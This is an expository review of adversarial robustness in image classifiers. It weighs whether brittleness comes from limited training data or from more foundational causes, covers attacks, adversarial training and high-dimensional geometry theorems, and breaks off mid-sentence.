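# Can better training data fix the brittleness of neural networks?

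## The two explanations and the terms needed to compare them

To train a neural network to classify images, developers collect a large set of labelled photographs and adjust the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on photographs not used in training. Networks that do very well on these tests still fail, to their developers' surprise, after changes that should not matter. Researchers call this brittleness.

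Some of these failures come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies them although their true class is unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a different class, and on ordinary photographs the changes they found were too small for people to see. Heaven (2019), in the *Nature* feature *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, gives the example of an altered image of a lion that a network labels a library. Other failures happen without an attacker because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Heaven also describes researchers who made some of the best classifiers of 2018 fail by rotating familiar objects, and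 an unaltered photograph of a dragonfly that a classifier labelled a manhole cover.

The data explanation attributes brittleness to training data that covers too little of the world. The network learns patterns that hold in that data but fail outside it, so broader data should fix the problem. The rival, foundational explanation attributes brittleness to high-dimensional geometry, to the networks, or to how developers train them, in which case more data won't fix it. Each explanation covers several distinct claims, and much of the dispute comes from people testing one claim and drawing conclusions about another.

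### Classifiers, distributions and norms

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and returns one of $k$ classes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so $n$ is 3,072. CIFAR-10, a collection of such images in ten classes, is the standard dataset for studying brittleness. A network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

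The training distribution is the source of the training examples. It determines which things appear, how often, from what angle and in what light. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ over examples from this distribution. The loss is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ for an input $x$ a low score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Test images usually come from the same distribution as the training images, so clean accuracy provides little information about how the model performs on images from elsewhere.

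Mathematicians measure how slight a change is with a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses three. The $L_0$ measure counts how many values changed, the $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm, or maximum norm, is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest alteration an attacker may make under the chosen norm. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by up to eight steps.

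*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases the case for ignoring such changes on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences below that level. This reasoning doesn't cover a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is eight times coarser. The larger budget is based on the observation that people still name the same object after changes of that size.

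### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

In their attack, Szegedy and colleagues tried to find the shortest $r$ for which $f(x+r)$ equals a chosen wrong class and $x+r$ is still a valid image. Finding the shortest $r$ exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of $r$ and the loss for the wrong class, and searched for the weighting that gave the shortest $r$ that still produced that class.

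Goodfellow and colleagues found a much cheaper method. Training already uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. An attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

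This is the fast gradient sign method. Stronger gradient attacks take many small steps of this kind and pull the result back inside the budget after each step.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget. Evaluators cannot try every alteration, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may find failures that the earlier ones missed. For example, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used new attacks to show that defensive distillation, a defence that had withstood existing attacks, offered limited protection. To make such overestimates rarer, researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Three use gradients, and the fourth only queries the model's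 outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at set budgets.

Adversarial training uses the attack as a teacher. At each step the developer attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered inputs correctly. In its usual form the method solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

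The inner maximum is reached at the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows for one training example. The weights with the lowest average loss under those worst perturbations give the outer minimum. In practice, an attack approximates the inner maximum, and the approximation is only as good as the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equally weighted mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which cut the error on handwritten digits under their own attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

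### The linear argument

Researchers first suspected that adversarial examples were caused by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that linear behavior is enough to cause them. Even a plain linear classifier has the same weakness if its input has enough dimensions, because many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

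Take a linear classifier that separates cats from dogs in 32 by 32 images. Its score is $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each of the 3,072 inputs and $b$ is a constant; a positive score means cat. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.0314, wants to push the score down, and so moves each value by 0.0314 against the sign of its weight. Each move shifts the score by only 0.000314, but all of the moves push the same way:

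$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each move. Most of the contributions cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

A cat image with a score of 0.5 is still classified as a cat after the random perturbation but not after the aligned one, although the two perturbations have exactly the same size under all three measures. The ratio between the shifts they cause in the score is the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 here and about 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random signs, the probability that randomly chosen signs produce even half of the aligned shift is below $10^{-166}$.

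So a model can appear stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise hardly helped against attacks. A network trained on digits without noise had an error rate of 89.4 per cent on attacked digits. When they trained with random noise of the same size as the attack, the error rate was 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another.

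The arithmetic does need a qualification. What matters is the shift compared with the clean score. The attack succeeds when the score is smaller in size than $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. That sum, 30.72 in the example, is the classifier's Lipschitz constant under the maximum norm: the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. But the clean score is itself a sum over 3,072 inputs. If every pixel carried a steady piece of evidence for the right class, the clean score would grow with the dimension just as fast as the attack does, and dimension would drop out of the comparison. The danger comes when a model spreads its weight over many inputs that each carry little evidence. Real data can put a model in that position. A logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, told handwritten threes from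 sevens with 1.6 per cent error in the same paper. Under an attack with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 99 per cent. (People can still read digits altered by that much, because the images are nearly black and white.)

A model's weights depend on its data and training, so the linear argument, which people often cite for the foundational explanation, does not by itself settle which explanation is right.

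Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence that the argument also applies to deep networks. With a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, the attack raised a network's error to 87.15 per cent, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6 per cent. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted.

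Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linear explanation by counting the regions along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, and lines in attack directions crossed more than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation, but it rules out only the strict version, in which the network is a single linear function around each image. A looser version survives because the slopes may barely differ from region to region, and counting regions does not measure the slopes.

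Researchers have also used dimension as an explanation without testing it. In ACM Queue's *Research for Practice*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt admits that he and his co-authors claimed in a 2017 paper that high dimensionality gives attackers more room, without having run any experiment on the effect of dimension.

### What "more contextualised data" can mean

Contextualised data show each thing in many settings or with accompanying information. The proposal to fix brittleness with such data conflates at least four different interventions.

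- More samples. Developers collect more photographs of the same kind from the same source. If the source shows lions mostly in dry grass, ten times as many photographs will show ten times as much dry grass.
- More varied settings. The added photographs show lions at night, in snow, from behind, half hidden by a fence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a version of this case in Heaven's article: most vision systems fail to register that a beer can is cylindrical because they learned from flat images, and learning in a three-dimensional environment, real or simulated, would help. He goes further than any dataset can, however, since he also wants systems that act in their environment and learn about causes by experiment.
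- Richer supervision. Each image comes with more than a class label. CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions, is the main example. Its developers usually train on hundreds of millions of pairs or more from the web, so it changes the number of samples and the variety of settings as well, and a comparison between CLIP and an older classifier cannot by itself credit the captions.
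- Deliberately attacked examples. This is adversarial training, seen as a way of adding data.

Attacked images don't fit well in the category of context. Goodfellow and colleagues note that augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, usually uses changes that developers expect in practice, such as shifting an image sideways. Attacked images are unlikely to occur naturally. They take their labels from the images they were made from, so they add no new observations of lions. They also depend on the model's current weights, so the developer has to make new ones as the model changes. A success for adversarial training therefore doesn't clearly support the data explanation, because it is at least as much evidence about the training objective as about the data.

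### Where a foundational fault could lie

The brittleness may come from the task itself. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all points lie very close to any set that contains a substantial fraction of them, which is called concentration of measure. If the images that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, then nearly every image is close to a misclassified one. Some theorems imply that, under certain assumptions, this is true for any classifier. If real images satisfy those assumptions, better data, networks and training would not remove the brittleness.

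A narrower possibility is that the brittleness comes from the network family, the set of functions that a given design can represent. Goodfellow and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and still assign different outputs to different points, but a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function to any accuracy, including functions that resist attack. Robust networks therefore exist in theory whenever the task allows a robust classifier. This result does not establish how large such a network must be or whether training would find it.

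The remaining possible cause is the training method. Ordinary training rewards only low average loss, so the network will learn any pattern that helps reduce it. Some of those patterns are non-robust features, which predict the class in the data but which a tiny change to the input can reverse. Others are shortcuts, which *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* defines as decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. The two explanations are hardest to tell apart here. If a network uses grass to recognise lions, the cause could be that the photographs always contain grass, or that the training never required the network to do without it. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change either the data or the training method and hold the other fixed.

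Finally, the definition of robustness may be at fault. The maximum norm treats every direction in pixel space alike, which is not how people judge changes to an image. Rotating a photograph by thirty degrees changes its pixels far more than any ordinary budget allows, but people would still give the object in it the same name. With a large enough budget, an attacker could really turn a three into an eight, and a classifier that still answered "three" would be wrong. Even perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would not rule out errors such as mistaking a dragonfly for a manhole cover.

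### How the dispute developed

According to *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), brittleness was already a well-known failing of the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed hand-written rules and broke down just outside their specialty. One might have expected large training sets to fix this, since a system that learns from data does not need an expert to foresee every case.

Szegedy and colleagues made that hope harder to hold. They found that networks with different designs, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassified the same adversarial example. If the errors came from the quirks of a particular sample, a second sample should have produced different errors. The finding is weaker evidence against the idea that data lack variety, because two subsets of one collection both lack whatever the collection leaves out.

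In Heaven's 2019 article, François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, stated the foundational view most bluntly: "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks." He wanted to give AI systems abilities that pattern-matching networks lack, particularly the ability to write their own algorithms. This was an expert's judgement, and the article reports no experiment that tests it against the alternatives. Others in the article were less definite. Bengio attributed the problem to the lack of a good model of what matters in an image, and hoped for richer environments and new ways of learning. Pushmeet Kohli's group at DeepMind proposed constraining training so that small changes in the input could not change the output.

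Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford, studied the reasons for such disagreements. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), she interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, including computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists and mathematicians, and asked what kept deep learning from reaching human-level performance on economically relevant tasks. They named 40 limitations. The optimists expected that more data and computing power would overcome most of these, or that new skills would emerge with scale. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that deep learning needed disproportionate amounts of data for each new feature. From the interviews, Cremer identified five open questions on which the two groups interpreted the same evidence differently: abstraction, generalisation, causal models, the emergence of planning, and whether a system must intervene in the world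 to learn about it.

Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, recast the interview answers as 34 capabilities still to be achieved. Several bear on brittleness, such as transferring what a system has learned to another domain and recognising the components of a scene in new combinations. The list also includes grammar and reading comprehension, which language models have since largely mastered with more data and computing power, so a capability's inclusion is weak evidence of a foundational fault. Cremer did not choose her sample to be representative and gave no verdict, so the interviews show which arguments researchers make but not how strong those arguments are.

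The question remained open. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) said that researchers still did not completely understand the sources of brittleness. In *Transgressing the boundaries* (2023), Hartmann and Richter still listed robustness among the problems for which deep learning lacks a theory.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in the table are this report's own. The foundational explanation does not predict a single outcome for a change of training method, because the outcome depends on where the fault is.

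| Change | Data explanation | Foundational explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The data grow, with the same source and training method | Robust accuracy climbs towards clean accuracy as the gaps fill. If the source itself lacks variety, failures in new settings persist. | Clean accuracy improves, while robust accuracy stays low or levels off well short of it. |
| The settings vary more, with the same amount of data and training method | Failures in unfamiliar settings become rarer, including in settings that the new data do not show. Small worst-case perturbations also succeed less often. | Failures become rarer mainly in settings close to the added ones. Small worst-case perturbations succeed about as often as before. |
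| The data stay fixed and the training method changes | Little improves, because the missing information is still missing. | Robust accuracy rises sharply if the fault lies in the training method. If it lies in the task's geometry, no method gets past a fixed ceiling. |

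## Theorems about any classifier in high dimensions

In the strongest version of the foundational explanation, the task itself makes classifiers brittle. Several teams published theorems about this possibility in 2018, and most of the theorems rely on concentration of measure.

### Concentration on a sphere

In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin introduce the idea with random points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. Points in the northern hemisphere, where the first coordinate $x_1$ is positive, belong to class A, and points in the southern hemisphere belong to class B. They ask how far a typical point lies from the equator, where $x_1 = 0$.

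The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of $x_1^2$ is $1/n$. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can reach a value $a$: the probability is at most the quantity's average divided by $a$. Setting $a = 1/\sqrt{n}$ gives

$$P\big(|x_1| \ge n^{-1/4}\big) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In that many dimensions, at most about 0.26 per cent of points on the unit sphere lie farther than 0.051 from the equator, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. On a sphere in three dimensions, about 95 per cent of points lie farther than 0.051 from the equator. The 0.26 per cent bound comes from Markov's inequality and is loose. The first coordinate nearly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so half of the points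 lie within about 0.0017 of the equator.

A tiny step can therefore move almost any point into the other class. The classifier that reads off the sign of $x_1$ is still correct after such a step, because a point that crosses the equator really does change class. Bastounis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this classifier is vulnerable. Their example shows only that the two classes lie close together. Adversarial examples keep their true class, so a theorem that explains them has to cover the error region, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

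### Small error regions that lie close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with a gap between the classes. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so no step shorter than 0.3 can change the true class.

Take any model that misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, and let $d(E)$ be the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest misclassified one. Gilmer and colleagues proved that

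$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share $q$ of the distribution below it. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size has the least surroundings. On a sphere, the error region that keeps farthest away from the other points is a round cap. In high dimensions even a cap that holds 1 per cent of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, and nearly all the other points are near the equator too. With 500 dimensions, the formula puts the nearest error at an average distance of roughly 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent, and roughly 0.23 for one in ten million. The theorem assumes that the data cover the spheres evenly and that the model makes some errors. It assumes nothing about the model's design.

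Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move points only along their own sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 away from random inner points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random inner points were 1.25 apart. For networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the greatest that their error rates allowed.

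So on this task a model can become more robust only by making fewer errors, and the theorem does not limit a model that makes none. One of the three designs, a network that squares its hidden units, reached that point. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which suits the problem. After one million training points, the boundary was wrong along most of its 500 axes, although testing on 20 million points again revealed no error. After 50 million training points, the boundary lay entirely between the two spheres, and the network had no adversarial examples. More data from the same source removed the brittleness completely, as the data explanation predicts, but only with a network that matched the task.

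The training objective mattered too. Gilmer and colleagues started the same network with weights that produced no errors, then trained it further. The average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to classify the spheres robustly, using the distances between points. Two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere 1.84, while a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails, because an outer point's nearest neighbours usually lie on the inner sphere. But the distances are so regular that a feature built from them gives a near-perfect classifier, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. Photographs have no such regularity, but the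 result shows that high dimension alone doesn't rule out a robust classifier for the spheres.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every concentrated space. In such a space, nearly all points (say, more than 99 per cent) lie within a short distance $b$ of any set that holds at least half of the probability. Suppose a classifier errs on 1 per cent of inputs. If fewer than half of all inputs lay within $b$ of an error, the remaining inputs would hold more than half of the probability, so more than 99 per cent of inputs would lie within $b$ of them. That is impossible, because the errors make up 1 per cent of inputs and none of them lies that close. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within $b$ of an error, and by the same property, nearly all inputs lie within $2b$ of one.

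Mahloujifar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the prediction differs from the true class of the altered input, so they would not call the hemisphere classifier vulnerable. Their theorem covers spheres, normal distributions, the cube and any input made of $n$ independent components. In the last case, an attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ components. But pixels are far from independent, since neighbouring ones are usually almost equal, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

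Gilmer and colleagues had a partial answer for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial error region that contains 1 per cent of the digits and lies at an average straight-line distance of 6.59 from them, so no theorem can prove from a 1 per cent error rate on MNIST alone that errors must be closer than that. Such a region is possible because digits, unlike points on the spheres, vary much more in some directions than in others, and a region at the end of a long direction can be far from most digits. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, but its nearest errors were at an average distance of 1.3. That is about five times closer than its error rate required, so the cause has to lie in how the network was built or trained.

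### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result in which no error rate appears. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that class $c$ reaches anywhere in the cube; a class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U_c = 1$. The classifier must assign no more than half of the cube to class $c$. With a budget $\epsilon$ in straight-line distance, a random image of the class is then misclassified or can be moved to a point with another label with probability at least

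$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The theorem applies to perfect classifiers because it counts every move to another label, including moves that change the true class, as in the hemisphere example.

The strength of the guarantee is highly sensitive to $U_c$. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.74. If a class were spread evenly over a cube with sides 99.3 per cent as long as those of the cube of all possible images, its density $U_c$ would be about two billion, and the guarantee at 1.74 would disappear. Real classes fill far less of the full cube, because nearly every point in it looks like static.

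The guarantee is weaker still under the maximum norm, which most experiments use. Shafahi and colleagues note that better proofs would not help much, since some ways of dividing the cube nearly reach the limit. For example, suppose the class depends on whether one pixel value is above 0.5. If images fill the cube evenly, only about 6 per cent of them lie within 8/255 of the boundary, however many pixels they have. A straight-line budget of 1.74, which can count as "small" in these theorems, lets every image cross, because it is more than enough to turn that one pixel from black to white.

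Shafahi and colleagues also argue that high dimension does not itself cause the vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to image size, so doubling the sides of the image doubles the straight-line distance an attacker needs. Networks with ordinary training still became much more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. Since the limit had not changed, Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to weak training. With adversarial training, the networks behaved as the theorem predicts.

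Shafahi and colleagues then compared two tasks of nearly equal dimension, digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels and CIFAR-10 with its 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that this is largely due to complexity, because photographs vary in more ways than digits, so their classes spread over more of the cube and $U_c$ is lower. This is a problem for the data explanation, because including lions at night, in snow and from behind spreads the class "lion" more widely, which by this theorem lowers the limit on robustness for any classifier that has to handle them all. The effect matters only if models are close to that limit.

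Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, estimated how near they are. They assume that a generator turns a list of $d$ random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into an image. The generator must also be smooth. In the simplest case it has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so a step of length 1 in the list of numbers changes the image by at most $L$. If no class contains more than half of the images, then the share of images whose predicted class an attacker can change with a perturbation of length $\eta$ or less is at least

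$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$ the share is 83 per cent. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so a perturbation of $2L$ is tiny relative to the image when $d$ is large and $L$ is modest. The theorem concerns changes of prediction rather than errors, and it also applies to human vision. If people resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many inputs.

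Fawzi and colleagues trained a 100-input generator on CIFAR-10 and compared the theorem with real networks. The theorem implies that, for at least a quarter of images, a perturbation of at most 10 per cent of the image's length can change the prediction. The corresponding figure was 0.02 per cent for an ordinary network and 0.2 per cent for one with adversarial training, so the networks were about 500 and 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires. The 10 per cent figure depends on how well the generator imitates photographs and on an estimate of its smoothness, but an error in these would have to be very large to account for the difference.

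Fawzi and colleagues also tested the ordinary network against an attacker who could use only images that the generator can produce. The network then resisted perturbations of up to 0.59 per cent, about thirty times more than before, so most of its fragility concerned inputs unlike anything in the data. They proved that much of this fragility is avoidable in principle. A classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest image that the generator can make resists perturbations of at least half of that 0.59 per cent, even when the attacker can use any image.

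They also proved that, under the same assumptions, two classifiers that rarely disagree can be fooled by many of the same perturbations. This gives a geometric explanation for Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples carry over between networks trained on different data.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

All of these theorems depend on inputs being close to the edge of their region. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that natural images might lie near the centre. If they do, the theorems don't explain why small changes fool a classifier.

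In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that images of different classes lie more than twice the usual attack budget apart in MNIST, CIFAR-10, a collection of photographed house numbers and a reduced version of ImageNet, except for a handful of noisy images. This separation is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. One such classifier gives every point the label of the nearest image. An image moved by a distance $\epsilon$ is still within $\epsilon$ of its own class. If the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, it is still more than $\epsilon$ from every other class, so its label stays the same.

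*OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar separation for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. This is weaker evidence, because some of the distances are measured between the internal features of trained networks, and training pushes the classes apart in those features.

Yang and colleagues measured only a few collections of images, and a much larger collection might contain pairs from different classes that are closer together. Applying the rule above also requires knowing every possible image of each class. When the rule uses only the training images, it does badly on photographs because the nearest training image often shows something else. So the separation they measured means that the geometry of these classes doesn't prevent a robust classifier from existing at the usual budgets, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one.

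*Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) generalized this reply. It proved that a robust classifier exists when each class keeps almost entirely to a small part of the space and these parts are far enough apart. Small volume alone is not sufficient, since two thin sheets can touch. Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. If images lie on an infinitely thin surface, they suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel to thicken the surface, so that their theorem applies again. But in thousands of dimensions, images on a slightly thickened surface still have an enormous density, and the theorem's guarantee weakens as the density grows.

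More recent work has not settled the matter. Bastounis and colleagues maintain that the theorems give a plausible high-level explanation of why current classifiers are vulnerable. They concede a gap between rigorous results and practice, and expect future theorems to use more realistic assumptions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) lists the result about localised classes next to the inevitability theorems, and treats whether adversarial examples are avoidable in principle as an open question.

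### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Even if the general theorems don't apply to real images, how often a model errs may be linked to how close its errors are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for this link around individual images.

Start with an image that the model classifies correctly and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Assume that the boundary of the error region is flat near the image and lies at a straight-line distance $d$. Only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model errs when it exceeds $d$, so the error rate in noise is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.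 Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the image. On CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. A model can therefore classify 99 per cent of such copies correctly and still have an error very close to the image.

| Error rate in noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ | Distance to the nearest error |
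|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 0.50 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Training data that only reduce average error improve robustness very slowly. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million moves the nearest error only 2.6 times farther away, and halving it from 1 per cent moves the nearest error by about 0.02. Researchers often limit changes to CIFAR-10 images to a straight-line distance of 0.5, and a model that makes no errors within that distance can make at most about one error in 3.5 million noisy copies.

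The distance is also proportional to $\sigma$, so a model that keeps its error rate at 1 per cent while the noise doubles has its nearest error twice as far away. Data or training that help a model withstand larger changes should therefore increase this distance more than data that improve its performance under mild ones.

How much this matters for real networks depends on how close their decision boundaries are to flat. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each image, they found the noise level at which the model made errors 1 per cent of the time, and then attacked the image. Most of the errors they found were at about the distance the formula predicts. Training with noise increased that distance, and adversarial training increased it more.

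The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions implies that the median distance from the noisy copies to an error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, whatever the shape of the error region. The estimate for the clean image assumes a flat boundary, which a model may not have. If all the errors lay outside a large ball around the clean image, random noise could reach them regularly even though the clean image was far from every one. One adversarially trained MNIST network did violate the flatness assumption, since it resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

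Errors on noisy images are hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images but generalized poorly to new ones, so more training data might narrow the gap.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

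Lower error goes with greater robustness in the results so far. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which the two conflict. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

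Suppose $p$ is 0.95. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, and an attacker who can change each value by less than 1 cannot change its answer. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, with its average shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct class. But if $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, a classifier that averages all $d$ weak features is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. The weak features are a pure example of non-robust features. With 3,072 of them, $\eta$ is about 0.054, so an attacker who moves each one by 0.11, a ninth of its standard deviation, shifts all their averages to the wrong class.

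The theorem applies to every classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then its robust accuracy under a maximum-norm budget of $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The reason is that an attacker can make two kinds of input indistinguishable. If the attacker shifts the weak features of an ordinary example of class $+1$, whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like a rare, unaltered example of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must treat both the same way. To classify the rare examples correctly, it has to rely on the weak features, and then it misclassifies the attacked ordinary examples, which are 19 times more common when $p$ is 0.95. At that value of $p$, robust accuracy can be at most 19 per cent when clean accuracy is 99 per cent, and at most 1.9 per cent when clean accuracy is 99.9 per cent.

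*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern among 18 ImageNet models. According to its fitted curve for the maximum norm, fooling a model with 80 per cent accuracy takes a perturbation about a third as large as fooling one with 60 per cent accuracy. The models also differ in design, so this correlation can't show that accuracy itself caused the difference.

Ford and colleagues point out that such observations are compatible with theorems that tie robustness to low error. The theorems limit how robust a classifier can be at a given error rate, and current classifiers may be so far below that limit that they can gain robustness while losing some accuracy. The measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 above fit that description.

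The trade-off also depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If $p$ is 1, the bound disappears, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature is both perfect and robust. The class separation that Yang and colleagues measured implies that a perfect and robust classifier exists for the image collections they examined, so any trade-off observed there must come from the networks, their training or a shortage of data. Where the strong feature is unreliable, more photographs from the same source do not change $p$, but inputs that carry more information, such as several views of the same object, could raise it.

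## Theorems about data, network size and training

Yang and colleagues found that image classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at the usual perturbation sizes. Developers still have to find one using a finite number of images, a network of limited size and a training method that may favour a classifier that isn't robust. Theorists have traced brittleness to each of these limits, but only a shortage of images would clearly support the view that brittleness comes from the training data.

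### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The strongest theoretical argument for the data explanation comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They study a task with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose inputs scatter around a class average:

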